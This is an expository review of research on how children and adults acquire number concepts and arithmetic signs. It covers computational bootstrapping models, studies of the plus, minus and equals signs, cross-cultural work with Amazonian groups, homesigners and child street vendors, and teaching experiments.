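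A 2020 experiment also challenges Barner's separation of small and large numbers. Das, Cheyette and colleagues cite it in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*: extra practice at counting small sets helped children learn the cardinal principle sooner. If small number words had nothing to do with learning to count out larger sets, that practice should have helped only with small sets. But the practice may have taught the counting procedure directly.

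### A model that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, turned bootstrapping into a working computer model. The model has to find a rule that takes a set of objects and returns the right number word. It starts with these building blocks:

- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
- operations on sets, such as removing one member
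- logical operations such as "and", "not" and "if"
- the memorised count list, with the ability to move to the next or previous word
- recursion, which lets a rule use itself as one of its own steps

A two-knower's rule is simple. If the set has one member, answer "one"; if it has two, answer "two"; otherwise give no answer. The rule for a child who understands counting is hardly longer:

```
If the set has exactly one member, answer "one".
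Otherwise, remove one member, apply this whole rule
to what is left, and answer with the next word in the list.
```

Given three ducks, the rule removes one and starts again with two. It removes another and starts again with one duck, for which the answer is "one". The answer for two ducks is therefore the next word, "two", and the answer for three is "three". The rule works for any set, as long as the list has enough words.

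The model is given none of these rules. It searches through combinations of the building blocks and scores each candidate rule *L* by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(L \mid \text{data}) \propto P(L) \prod_i P(w_i \mid \text{set}_i, L)$$

The first factor is the rule's probability before the model gets any examples, which is higher for short rules and much lower for recursive ones. The rest of the formula measures how well the rule predicts each word *w* that a speaker uses for a set. Piantadosi and colleagues generated the examples by computer, using the frequencies of number words in recorded speech to children, and deliberately mislabelled some of the sets.

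In the main simulation, which uses a list of ten words, a rule scores 0.775 on an example if it gives the right word, 0.025 if it gives the wrong word, and 0.1 if it gives no answer. Giving no answer is therefore better than guessing, which is why the model leaves the larger words undefined at first. The recursive rule starts with a penalty of about 70 billion to one, but each example with four or more objects raises its odds against the three-knower's rule by a factor of about 3.6 on average, even with the mislabelled sets. Ignoring the difference in length between the rules, about 20 such examples cancel the penalty. These examples take time to accumulate because large number words are rare in speech to children.

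The model went through the one-, two- and three-knower stages and then switched to the counting rule. Its results also counter the objection from Rips and colleagues. The model gave a very low probability to a rule in which numbers start over after five, because that rule is longer than the counting rule and makes wrong predictions. When the researchers labelled the examples according to that rule instead, the model learned it, so it was not restricted to the ordinary numbers in advance. However, the researchers had to steer its search towards suitable rules.

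The timing of the switch is less impressive, because it depends on a penalty that the researchers chose. With no penalty, the model switched soon after learning "one". With a very large penalty, it remained a four-knower for a long time. The model also starts with exact tests for one, two and three, so it does not explain how a child comes to have them. Its final rule only gives the number word for a set, and doesn't include the separate knowledge that children need for the frog test.

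Das and colleagues address some of these gaps with program synthesis, which automatically builds programs to do a required job. Their model searches for a whole system of number knowledge, treated as a small programming language, rather than the single rule that Piantadosi and colleagues searched for. It starts with parallel individuation and the approximate number system, each able to compare and add quantities in its own way. It also starts with a count list whose words have no meanings yet and a general ability to define new kinds of object recursively. The model has to discover that the steps from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three" both match adding an object. Storing that one pattern takes less memory than storing three separate meanings. It then extends the pattern by defining "five" as one more than four, without having to represent five separate objects.

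The newer model is closer to Carey's theory, because comparing words with small sets drives the change. In the earlier model, the change happens as examples with larger numbers accumulate, so more practice with "one" to "three" would not make it happen sooner. In the newer model, that practice does make it happen sooner, as in the 2020 experiment. The newer model also has several stages after give-N. At first it compares or adds large numbers by counting up from one. It learns only afterwards that words further along in the count list mean larger numbers, and that the next word means exactly one more.

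However, the model searched only 75 possible systems of number knowledge, and the researchers had included the stages seen in children. Choosing the right system from such a list is much easier than inventing it. The model also reproduces only the direction of the differences between English, Chinese and Slovenian learners, not their size.

### The list before the meanings

Children learn a list of number words in order before they know which quantities most of the words refer to. Adults treat "five comes after four" and "five is one more than four" as nearly the same fact, but a child can know the first for a year or two without knowing the second. At first, children may not have full command even of the order. Spelke notes that children who add by counting usually start again from "one", as if they could not begin the list in the middle.

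Children can also learn something from the form of the list alone. English number words have little pattern up to 20, but after that the same endings repeat in every set of ten, and after 100 the whole list repeats. Barner suggests that children use this pattern to work out that numbers never end, an idea they reach at about five and a half or six. Children who believed this and did very well on the one-more test could count to at least 80 on average. Children could not learn that numbers never end just by looking at objects, because every collection they see is finite.

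The text used to train a language model contains many examples of the count list, including the order of the words and the repeating tens. It also contains sentences in which four frogs and one more make five. But both computer models of how children learn number words start with the ability to recognise exactly how many objects are in a small set, and use it to work out what the words in the list mean. A model trained only on text would have to learn their meanings in some other way.

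## Studies of how children learn plus, minus and equals signs

A child who can count out five objects still has to learn what +, − and = mean in a written sum. There is good evidence that children understand adding and taking away before they understand these signs, but much of the research cited for this is about numerals and number words.

Martin Hughes, in *Children and Number* (1986), gave preschool children the same small sums in different forms. In one, Hughes put bricks in a box, let the child watch more go in or some come out, and asked how many were inside. In another, the child had to imagine the objects. A third mentioned no objects and asked only questions such as "What does two and one make?" Many children could solve sums with very small numbers when they involved bricks or imagined objects, but not when no objects were mentioned. Being unable to see objects does not fully explain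 this difficulty, since the children could not see the imagined objects either. They also seem to need the numbers to refer to quantities of something, such as bricks. CSEN (2026), the scientific council of France's education ministry, suggests a version of the box game to teachers.

Hughes also asked schoolchildren to show on paper that bricks had been added or taken away. They understood what had happened to the bricks but did not use + or − to record it, although they wrote both signs in their school exercises. Their difficulty was with the signs for adding and taking away, not with putting number on paper in general. According to an article on NRICH, a mathematics education website, Hughes showed that young children could record quantities they had counted, using marks of their own choosing.

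### Large sums without signs

The experiments of Gilmore and colleagues are the best-known evidence that children can do symbolic arithmetic before anyone teaches them how. In one problem, described in Harvard Gazette's *Children can perform approximate math without arithmetic instruction*, Sarah has 64 candies and gives 13 away, John has 34, and the child has to say who has more. The children were five or six years old and could count, but had had no arithmetic lessons. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

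| Task | Children | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, spoken only | 20 | 65.0% |
| Addition with pictures, in the laboratory | 20 | 73.3% |
| Addition with pictures, at school | 37 | 63.9% |
| Subtraction with pictures | 29 | 67.7% |
| Comparing two numbers, with pictures | the same 29 | 80.4% |

All five scores were reliably better than guessing. The children at school came from a less wealthy community and worked in a noisier place, which may explain their lower score. In Barth's 2005 study, children of this age had failed spoken problems of the same kind. Gilmore and colleagues attribute that failure to the problems' more complicated wording.

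The children solved the problems without working out exact answers. When the experimenters went back to two addition problems that 12 of the children had just got right and asked how many candies Sarah had altogether, the children could not give the exact number. Children also failed when the experimenters changed John's number so that only an exact calculation could show who had more. Gilmore and colleagues conclude that the children turned the number words into rough amounts and then used the approximate number system, as they would with dots.

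The pattern of errors partly supports this. Children did worse as the two final amounts got closer, the ratio effect. The standard model also predicts that subtraction should be harder than addition, because the error depends on the numbers in the problem, not on the answer. The spoken problem 24 + 27 and the candy problem 64 − 13 both come to 51. With *w* = 0.25, the error in the first is 0.25 × √(24² + 27²), or about 9, and in the second 0.25 × √(64² + 13²), or about 16. Children were less accurate at subtracting than at comparing two numbers. But addition, which should be about as easy as comparing, fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. With groups this small, these results support the model only weakly.

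None of these problems contained an operator sign. The numbers were symbolic, spoken by the experimenter and shown as numerals on pictures of bags, but the operations were described in ordinary English, such as "she gets nineteen more". In pilot tests of subtraction, children had trouble understanding that something was being taken away when the bags stood still, so the experimenters made one bag move out from behind the other. The study therefore shows that children can connect number words to amounts and estimate the result of a change they understand, but it did not test whether they could read "64 − 13".

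Gilmore and Spelke (2008), in *Children's understanding of the relationship between addition and subtraction*, used similar animations to test whether untaught five-year-olds know that adding and then removing the same number changes nothing. For example, a hidden set of 42 gained 10 and lost 10, and the child compared it with 63. With dots, 20 children were right 75% of the time on such problems, against 59% when the numbers added and removed were different. With numerals on bags, a group of 32 scored 70% and 55%, and 55% is no better than guessing. Children could therefore recognize that equal changes cancel out, even though they could not estimate the result of two unequal changes in a row. With numerals, they may have recognized this partly by noticing that they heard "10" twice.

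Another 17 children had to make exact comparisons, such as comparing 36 + 40 − 40 with 35, and scored only 54%. A child who understood that the 40s cancelled out and knew that 36 comes after 35 would always be right. A child who remembered only a rough amount would be right about 53% of the time under the standard model with *w* = 0.25. As Gilmore and Spelke acknowledge, the children may have understood the principle but forgotten the exact starting number.

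### Do dots and numerals draw on one ability?

If children solve problems with numerals by turning them into rough amounts, those who are good at adding dots should also be good at adding numerals. In *The developmental onset of symbolic approximation*, Xenidou-Dervou, Gilmore and colleagues (2015) gave both tasks to about 390 Dutch kindergartners. The tasks used the same animations, except that one showed boxes with numerals instead of dots. Children scored 64% with dots and 57% with numerals, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. With numerals, they did no better when the ratio was easy than when it was hard.

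A correlation of 0.24 looks like evidence for two separate abilities, but these tests could not have produced a high one. Each had 24 questions with two possible answers. A child with a 60% chance of getting each question right will vary from one such test to the next by luck alone, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{24}} = 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points. The children's actual scores had standard deviations of about 11 points with dots and 12 with numerals, so most of the differences between children were probably luck. The results a year later fit this. Kindergarten scores with dots correlated at only 0.19 with the same children's scores on the same test in first grade, and scores with numerals at 0.41. Tests this noisy could hardly correlate above 0.3 with each other even if they measured exactly the same thing.

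Other results in the study are better evidence that numerals require something extra. Between kindergarten and first grade, when formal lessons began, the average score rose by four points with dots and by ten with numerals, and the ratio effect appeared with numerals for the first time. Among 52 English-speaking children, the ability to name two-digit numerals correlated at 0.50 with adding numerals and at 0.02 with adding dots. The Dutch children only saw the numerals, whereas Gilmore's experimenters had read them aloud. When Xenidou-Dervou and colleagues asked another group of Dutch five-year-olds to name nine two-digit numerals, the children named 4.3 correctly on average. Many of the kindergartners probably failed at adding numerals because they could not read them.

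Li, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Children's Non-symbolic, Symbolic Addition and Their Mapping Capacity at 4–7 Years Old*, tested the link more directly by giving 102 children in Beijing problems that mixed dots and numerals. In some problems, the children saw two groups of dots and compared the sum with a numeral. In others, they added two numerals and compared the sum with a group of dots. Both kinds of problem require some idea of how large an amount a numeral stands for.

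| Age group | Dots only | Numerals only | Dots added, compared with a numeral | Numerals added, compared with dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 52% | 52% | 55% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% | 70% | 65% |
| 6 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| 7 | 78% | 88% | 83% | 70% |

Five-year-olds did about as well on the mixed problems as on the others, so they had connected numerals with amounts before formal lessons. By age seven, in first grade, they did better with numerals than with dots. They may have been calculating exactly by then, which would also explain why they did worst when the last step was to judge a group of dots.

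Li and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that children can add dots at four but numerals only at five, though that order is plausible. The youngest group, whose average age was about three years and eight months rather than four, scored above chance with dots (56%) but not with numerals (52%), and the difference between the two scores was not significant. These children also showed no ratio effect. Across all ages, scores with dots and numerals correlated at 0.52, but the correlation fell to 0.26 after the researchers controlled for age, since older children are better at both.

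Together these studies make it likely that children use their sense of amount when they first estimate with numerals. They don't show how much of the skill comes from that sense and how much from knowing the numerals. As in Gilmore's experiments, the screen showed no + sign. Children watched dots or numerals move behind a box and learned from this that they had to add.

### Choosing the operation

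When children meet the signs, they have to work out which situations each one covers. *Representing Addition and Subtraction* reports a teaching trial in which five-year-olds repeatedly turned stories into signs and signs into stories. They said aloud what they were doing, and could use fingers, cubes or tally marks to find an answer. Children in other schools had their usual lessons. The researcher then read short stories to 90 children from each group. On one day the children said whether a story called for adding or subtracting, and on another they worked out the answer, with cubes to help.

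Children who had practised translating were better at choosing the operation but not significantly better at finding answers. Surprisingly, both groups were better at finding the answer than at naming the operation, even though guessing between two operations would be right half the time. Children could evidently act out a story with cubes and count what was left without recognising it as a subtraction. The trial was weaker than a proper experiment because the researcher did not assign schools at random or test the children beforehand, and teachers chose which children took the tests.

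Children did best on stories that put two amounts together, less well when an amount changed, and worst when they had to compare two amounts, for example to say how many more toys Mary has than Neil when Mary has five and Neil has three. Nobody gives or takes anything in that story, so a child who has learned that minus means "take away" has no reason to write it as 5 − 3, which is the usual way.

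In *Counting mental strategies as new mathematical operations*, Womack describes the same problem with 11 − 6. A child can count back six from 11 to reach 5, or count up from 6 to 11 in five steps. Both methods give the same answer, but to a young child they are different actions. Womack cites Sue Gifford (1990), who observed that children read signs as actions rather than relationships and have trouble connecting minus with finding a difference. One child, given a "how many more?" problem, said, "I don't know the sign for adding on." Another invented a sign like a skipping rope joining the two numbers.

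Womack spent 14 weeks with a small group of five- and six-year-olds in a village school in the English Lake District, using numbered stepping stones. The children invented a horizontal arrow to mean the number of steps between two stones, and could use it. With so few children and no comparison class, the project cannot show that invented signs teach arithmetic better than the usual ones. It does suggest that young children can cope with written signs for operations when each sign stands for one action, whereas the conventional minus sign stands for at least two.

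### The equals sign

Young children can grasp equality, since most of those in Cheng and Kibbe's button experiments could make two unequal piles equal. Yet children misread the equals sign for years after they start school. *An experimental investigation into children's misconceptions concerning the symbols for mathematical equality* lists misuse of the sign among the most common mistakes in the written arithmetic of ten- to twelve-year-olds.

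The standard test of whether children understand the equals sign is a problem such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The two sides must be equal, so the missing number is 9. Many children write 12, the sum of the numbers before the equals sign, or 15, the sum of all the numbers in the problem. They add correctly but take = to mean "write the answer" instead of "the same as". Psychologists call this mistaken interpretation the operational reading. Gifford also noticed that children treat the equals sign as a prompt to start adding.

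Nicole McNeil and Martha Alibali trace the operational reading of the equals sign, as "write the answer", to the sums that children practise. Nearly all of these have the operation on the left and a blank on the right, as in 3 + 4 = __. Reading the sign as "the same as" gives the same number in these sums, so children can't learn which reading is right from correct practice alone. McNeil and Alibali found that children who held most firmly to this pattern learned least from a lesson on problems with operations on both sides. On this account, practising the usual sums makes the problem worse because it strengthens a habit that fails when the format changes.

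The account also implies that a different format should help even if nobody explains the equals sign. McNeil and other colleagues tested this by having seven- and eight-year-olds practise the same addition facts in one of two layouts, either 9 + 8 = __ or __ = 9 + 8. Children who practised with the blank on the left understood equality better afterwards, even though they had handled no more objects than the others and only the layout of the problems differed.

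The operational reading becomes a serious obstacle in algebra. According to the Nuffield Foundation's review of research on algebraic reasoning, an expression such as 3*x* + 4 is both a calculation to carry out and an answer in its own right. A pupil who expects a single number after = will have nothing to write. Pupils also need to see that expressions that look different can be equivalent. Relating algebra to the structure of arithmetic, rather than to calculating answers, can help them see this.

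### Where the meaning of a sign comes from

Children can learn much of what + and − mean from experience with quantities. Adding makes a set larger, taking away makes it smaller, and each can undo the other. Children know this, at least roughly, before they can read the signs, and that knowledge lets them notice that 5 + 3 = 2 must be wrong.

But experience does not determine how the signs are used. Getting six sweets when you have two is a different event from getting two when you have six, but 2 + 6 and 6 + 2 are interchangeable. We also use the minus sign both for losing three toys and for having three fewer than your sister, which are different situations. Children have to learn these conventions from teaching or from how other people write sums.

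Of the three signs, the equals sign is the one children learn most through written practice. They come to understand "the same amount" by matching and sharing, but they learn when = expresses it from the equations they see, and children who see only a narrow set of equations learn the wrong rule. People can learn a good deal about a sign from equations alone. They can tell that the missing sign in 6 ? 2 = 8 is a plus without handling any objects, but only if they already know how 6, 2 and 8 are related. Researchers have also given language models puzzles with unmarked operators.

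## Comparisons across cultures, languages and jobs

Almost all the children in these experiments grew up hearing number words, so it is hard to tell what they learned from objects and what they learned from words. It is easier to tell with adults in a few societies who have dealt with quantities all their lives using few or no exact number words. Children who work in markets allow a different comparison, because they know number words and money but do much of their arithmetic outside school.

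### Languages with few number words

About 7,000 people in the Brazilian state of Pará speak Mundurukú, which has number words only up to five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 speakers, adults and children, and compared them with ten French adults. Only some of the Mundurukú speakers knew Portuguese or had been to school.

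When Mundurukú speakers named sets of dots, they used only the words for one and two exactly. They used their word for five, "one hand", for sets of five dots just 28% of the time, and also used it for six, seven, eight or nine dots. But they estimated well. Even the youngest group picked the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots 70.5% of the time. The average Weber fraction was 0.17 for the Mundurukú, against 0.12 for the French. In another task, participants saw two sets of dots go into a can and compared the total with a third set. Every Mundurukú group scored at least 80.7%, and they were as precise as the French.

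The Mundurukú and French participants differed on exact subtraction. They saw up to eight dots, saw some taken away, and pointed to a picture of what remained. The answer was always zero, one or two. The Mundurukú were nearly always right when the starting set had fewer than four dots. With eight dots, they scored 49.6%, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The size of the starting set had little effect on the French participants' scores.

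The standard model of the approximate number system predicts the score with eight dots surprisingly well. For 8 − 7, a person with a *w* of 0.17 would have an error of

$$0.17 \times \sqrt{8^2 + 7^2} \approx 1.8$$

dots, which is too large to tell one remaining dot from none or two. If the three answers come up equally often and the person picks the one nearest to the estimate, the expected score for problems starting with eight is 48%. For problems starting with three it is only 72%. The Mundurukú did much better than that with small sets, so they must have been doing something more exact, such as tracking each dot or naming the set.

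They do seem to understand what it means for two larger sets to be exactly equal. Izard, Pica and colleagues (2008), in *Exact Equality and Successor Function*, showed them red and black puzzle pieces in matching pairs. The experimenters put the red pieces into a can, then added, removed or swapped some. They took some red pieces back out and placed them beside the black ones, and the participants had to say whether the can was now empty. The participants found this hard but did better than chance, and they did equally well whether the answer depended on one piece or five. They also understood that swapping one piece for another leaves the number unchanged, which three-year-olds in Izard's puppet experiment did not.

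Most Mundurukú can recite the Portuguese number words in order. But when Izard and colleagues asked people who otherwise spoke only Mundurukú which of two Portuguese number words meant the larger number, the participants guessed whenever either number was above five. Like young children who can recite to ten, they could say the words in order without knowing what most of them meant.

The Pirahã, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have even fewer words for quantity. Gordon reported in *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004) that they did very poorly with more than three objects. He laid out a row of batteries, nuts or sticks, and seven Pirahã men tried to lay out the same number, according to ICT's *A tribe without numbers*. Their errors grew in proportion to the number of objects, as they would if the men were estimating. The linguist Daniel Everett objected in Scientific American's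 *Don't Count on It* that batteries and plastic sticks were a poor choice for a test because they were foreign to the Pirahã.

Frank, Gibson and colleagues (2008) repeated the matching tasks and got a different result. They showed 14 adults a line of up to ten spools of thread, and the adults almost always laid out the same number of balloons beside it. Science News' *Numbers beyond words* reports that the same adults often made mistakes when they had to remember the amount. The adults also had no word even for "one". When the experimenters started with ten spools and took them away one at a time, speakers used the supposed word for "one" for anything from one to six spools.

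A later retest again found that Pirahã speakers could not reliably match more than three objects, even when they had nothing to remember, so it is uncertain how well they can match objects in front of them. The evidence that they cannot remember larger exact numbers is more consistent, but it does not prove that their lack of number words is the cause. The Pirahã do not use money, units of measurement or ages in years, so they may have had little reason to practise being exact.

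### Four homesigners in Nicaragua

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, in *Number without a language model* (2011), studied four Nicaraguan adults in their twenties who had been deaf since childhood, could not learn Spanish by ear, and had never learned a sign language. They communicated with hearing people through their own gestures, known as homesign. They had jobs and earned money, so they had good reason to be exact about numbers. All four could recognise currency and judge its relative value, and three did better than chance on every money task, including judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit bill.

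The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things there were, but with larger sets they were often wrong by one or two. One held up nine fingers for ten sheep. When they could look at cards for as long as they liked, they were right every time for one, two and three items, but only 44% of the time for larger sets. The experimenter corrected their wrong answers and showed them how to reach the right one, so they did not mistake the task for estimation.

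The homesigners also knew that a set has one exact number. In one test, the experimenter put objects in a box, held up the matching number of fingers, and then either changed the contents or only stirred them. The homesigners repeated the experimenter's gesture 97% of the time when the number had stayed the same, and never when it had changed. They knew that a different number needed a different gesture, but they often couldn't work out which one.

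In six other tasks, the homesigners had to reproduce a number of objects or touches but not communicate it. They were right 93% of the time for sets up to three and 33% for larger ones. Four hearing Nicaraguan women who had not been to school scored 91% with the larger sets, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%. Both groups counted. The hearing women are the most informative comparison because, like the homesigners, they lived in Nicaragua and had no schooling, but they knew the Spanish number words.

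Four people are a small sample, and homesigners lack a full language, not just a list of number words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing children, reports that learning a first language late can affect even the handling of very small sets. The homesigners scored well with one to three items, so a general difficulty with quantity is unlikely, but they might have trouble with larger sets for reasons other than the missing number words.

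### As far as a person can count

Tsimane adults, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, differ in how far they can count, so researchers can compare people within one society. Their language has number words up to 100, but some adults know only the first few. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested 30 adults. Half could count no further than somewhere between six and 20, and the other half could count to at least 40.

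The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words* describes a task in which the experimenter laid pebbles in a line and the participant made another line with the same number. Participants could pair up the pebbles when the new line ran alongside the first, but pairing was much harder when it ran at a right angle. With the lines side by side, high counters made no mistakes, while low counters were right only 70% of the time with more than five pebbles. With the lines at right angles, low counters began to make mistakes at between seven and 11 pebbles, and high counters after 28.

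Each person switched from exact answers to estimates no later than the highest number they could count to, and usually a little before it. MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* gives the example of someone who can count to 15 and starts to make mistakes at 13 or 14. The test did not force this result, because each correct answer led to a larger number, so anyone able to go past their own count list had the chance to do so.

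Pitt and colleagues overstate their case when they call this unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact numbers possible, because they did not teach anyone new number words and then test them again. People who can count to 40 may also have had more schooling, traded more, or grown used to being careful with numbers. These differences could explain why people who counted higher did better in general, but they don't easily explain why each person's limit fell within their own count list.

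### Arithmetic learned at work

In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five child street vendors in the Brazilian city of Recife. The researchers posed as customers, and the children got almost every sum right. When the children later did the same sums in a formal test, they solved 74% of those presented as word problems but only 37% of those presented without a story.

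One 12-year-old had to work out the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. The child already knew the price of three and built up the total from it:

- three coconuts cost 105
- three more bring it to 210
- three more bring it to 315
- one more brings it to 350

Children learn at school to add a zero when multiplying by ten, which would have given 350 in one step. The vendor's method is slower, but every number in it is the price of some coconuts. In a 1993 book, *Street Mathematics and School Mathematics*, Terezinha Nunes (the same researcher under a later name), Schliemann and David Carraher argued that children keep track of what the numbers mean when they calculate aloud, but follow rules for digits when they calculate on paper. If they misremember a rule, they may not notice that the answer is absurd.

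*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,436 working children in Kolkata and Delhi. Undercover buyers ordered odd quantities so that the children could not answer from memory. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out 16 rupees for the potatoes and 21 for the onions, add them to get 37, and give 163 in change. In Kolkata, 95% to 98% of the 201 children tested got each sale right by the second try, and most did so in their heads. On a standard school test, only 54% could subtract two-digit numbers and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

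In Delhi, Banerjee and colleagues gave the same school test to 400 working children and 200 schoolchildren of the same age who did not work. The schoolchildren also played shopkeeper in a pretend market, with pen and paper and no time limit.

| Task in Delhi | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real or pretend | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% |
| Five imagined sales, average | 76% | 96% |
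| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

The gap between 97% and 15% exaggerates how much the children's skill depends on the market, because the sales required multiplication, addition and giving change, while the 15% is for long division. Another experiment used spoken addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers, some with a concrete context and some without. Working children were right 72% of the time with the context and 64% without it, while schoolchildren were right 73% of the time with it and 78% without it. Context therefore changed accuracy by 8 percentage points in one group and 5 in the other, much less than the 82-point gap between the sales and long division.

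Reading and writing do not explain the working children's difficulty either. In Delhi, only 11% could do a division problem when they heard it instead of reading it. Paying for correct answers and encouraging the children did not improve their scores, although encouragement made them less stressed. Banerjee and colleagues think that a sum without a context prompts working children to use school methods, which they have not mastered. The children's behaviour supports this, since only 4% used pen and paper for an imagined sale of something they sold, but 58% did for sums without a context.

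The market methods rely on the base-ten structure of number. To work out 11 × 43, many working children took 10 × 43 and added another 43 to get 473. Schoolchildren who needed 24 × 8 often wrote out eight 24s and added them, and some made tally marks and counted them. The researchers also gave other groups of children a story about a boy who takes 200 rupees to market and buys two vegetables. Without pen and paper, 36% of working children found how much money was left on the first attempt, compared with 1% of schoolchildren. This tested mental arithmetic as much as applying mathematics to real life, since the Delhi schoolchildren had solved 96% of the imagined sales when they could write. But they struggled in the pretend market even with paper, perhaps because the game was strange or exciting.

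None of these children learned arithmetic from handling goods alone. They knew number words and prices, and only 13% of the Kolkata children had left school before the end of fourth grade, when Indian schools teach division. Some may have served customers because they were already quick at sums. But school does not seem to have been the main source of their market skill. Working children who were still in school did far better at sums without a context than those who had left, but no better at the story about the boy at the market.

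The vendors' arithmetic is therefore grounded, since each number is the price of something and a mistake costs money. But the child has to work out that 1.4 kilograms of onions are worth 21 rupees, which nobody can perceive directly, by combining number words according to rules.

### An evolved capacity or a cultural invention

These studies are relevant to a dispute about where people's concepts of exact numbers come from. Alan Leslie, Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel suggested that people may be born with a concept of "one" and a rule for producing each next number by adding one. If so, children only have to learn which words go with numbers they can already represent.

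O'Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi, in *The Cultural Origins of Symbolic Number* (2021), argue that exact number beyond about four is a cultural invention. If it were part of human biology, like puberty, they reason, it should appear in every society, at about the same age and in much the same form. The Pirahã have no exact number words. Exact numbers would be useful to them in trade, yet they have rejected counting as outsiders' knowledge that they do not need. Tsimane children go through the same stages of learning number words as children in industrialised countries, but they start at about five instead of two.

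Counting systems also differ widely. In Yoruba, a West African language, the word for 45 is built as three twenties, minus ten, minus five. Some Torres Strait Islanders counted along 19 points on the body, from the little finger of the left hand to that of the right. If counting came from an inborn rule that adds one at a time, we would not expect a system based on subtraction.

The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez also holds that exact number is cultural, and calls the sense of quantity that people share with animals "quantical". *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* (Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann, 2012) reports that unschooled Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea had exact number concepts but used only the two ends of a line when placing numbers along it. People therefore seem to learn the number line, which some researchers had taken for a universal intuition.

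The variety of counting systems is the weakest part of the cultural argument, because languages vary at least as much and many linguists still believe in an inborn capacity for language. An inborn capacity for number might also need a trigger, such as hearing a count list. But a rule that adults don't use until somebody teaches them to count is hard to distinguish from a general ability to learn counting. The Mundurukú results partly support each side. People without a counting routine grasped exact equality, which fits an inborn idea of sameness of number. But they showed no sign of knowing that each later number word means a larger number, although Leslie's proposed rule would lead us to expect that they would know this.

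Stanislas Dehaene, who took part in the Mundurukú research, argues for an evolved "number sense". *Can You Count Your Chickens?*, in American Scientist, reports that he thinks the Mundurukú have not invented the "tool" of counting. On this view, evolution gave humans a sense of approximate quantity, and people in some societies invented a way to make it exact. This milder position fits the evidence better than an inborn list of numbers does, although it leaves open how much the approximate sense contributes once people can count.

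### Why larger numbers need a stand-in

A person can match two visible sets exactly without symbols by pairing their members. When one set is out of sight and has more than about four objects, the person needs something to stand for it. That stand-in must change whenever the set gains or loses a single member, and an estimate does not reliably do this.

*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes research with Indigenous Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for high exact numbers. They did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, but relied on spatial strategies where the Melbourne children used language. This result counts against the claim that only number words can make a quantity exact. A remembered pattern can also preserve an exact number, at least when the set is small enough to remember its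 pattern.

Fingers can also help people keep track of quantities, but only if people use them systematically. The homesigners had a gesture for each number but no fixed routine for getting from one to the next. They matched their fingers to objects they could see, but none did so when they felt a series of touches, where fingers would have helped most.

The Awetý, who live in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, have number words that describe a routine of counting along the fingers and toes. The word for ten means that our hands are complete, and the word for twenty means that our feet are complete. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 Awetý speakers. None had been to school outside their community, though some had attended local Indigenous schools. They scored 97% when reproducing a line of up to 20 blocks, 88% when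 reproducing knocks they had heard in random order, and 97% on subtraction with pictures of fruit. Twelve Brazilian Portuguese speakers scored 99%, 93% and 99% on the same tasks. With such small groups, the study could have missed modest differences, but the Awetý were clearly not estimating.

People with little or no formal schooling can therefore learn exact arithmetic if they have a way of counting and reasons to use it. Counting with words or body parts lets them remember a quantity by the last word or body part they reached, which is much easier than remembering the quantity itself. They can also use the same sequence to subtract without the objects, for example by going back three places from 17 to take away three. All the Awetý speakers stopped counting at 20 and said they couldn't go further in their language. Nobody has yet tested whether they can keep track of exact quantities above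 20.

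## Teaching experiments with objects, dots and invented numerals

Teaching experiments are a better test of cause than comparisons between existing groups. People who can count differ from people who can't in schooling, trade and much else, and older children differ from younger ones in more than their knowledge of symbols. Comparing such groups can show which abilities go together or come first, but not which ones produce the others. In a teaching experiment, researchers assign children at random to two groups, one of which practises with objects or dots while the other gets different practice. Children with helpful parents or a talent for mathematics should then be about equally common in both groups, so if one group does better afterwards, the practice is the likely reason.

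Children who compare sets of dots accurately also tend to do well at school arithmetic, but Dillon, Kannan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Cognitive science in the field* that this correlation doesn't show that one skill helps the other. The sense of quantity used to compare dots might make arithmetic easier to learn, or children who hear a lot about numbers at home might become good at both. If the sense of quantity does help, training children to compare dots should improve their arithmetic.

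Trials can also show whether adding more grounded experience to what a child already knows is enough to improve the child's arithmetic. Because the children in these trials had already heard many number words, the trials can't show what objects would teach a child who had never heard one.

Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation *s* of individual scores:

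$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{taught}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

If scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the taught group scores higher than 58% of the comparison group when the effect size is 0.2, and higher than 79% when it is 0.8.

### Blocks, rods and counters

Teachers call the objects they use in mathematics lessons manipulatives. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Teaching Mathematics With Concrete Manipulatives* (Carbonneau, Marley and Selig, 2013) combined 55 studies covering 7,237 students from kindergarten to college. Most compared lessons in which students handled objects to lessons that used only written symbols. The average effect size was 0.37 in favour of objects, but the effect depended heavily on the study's design.

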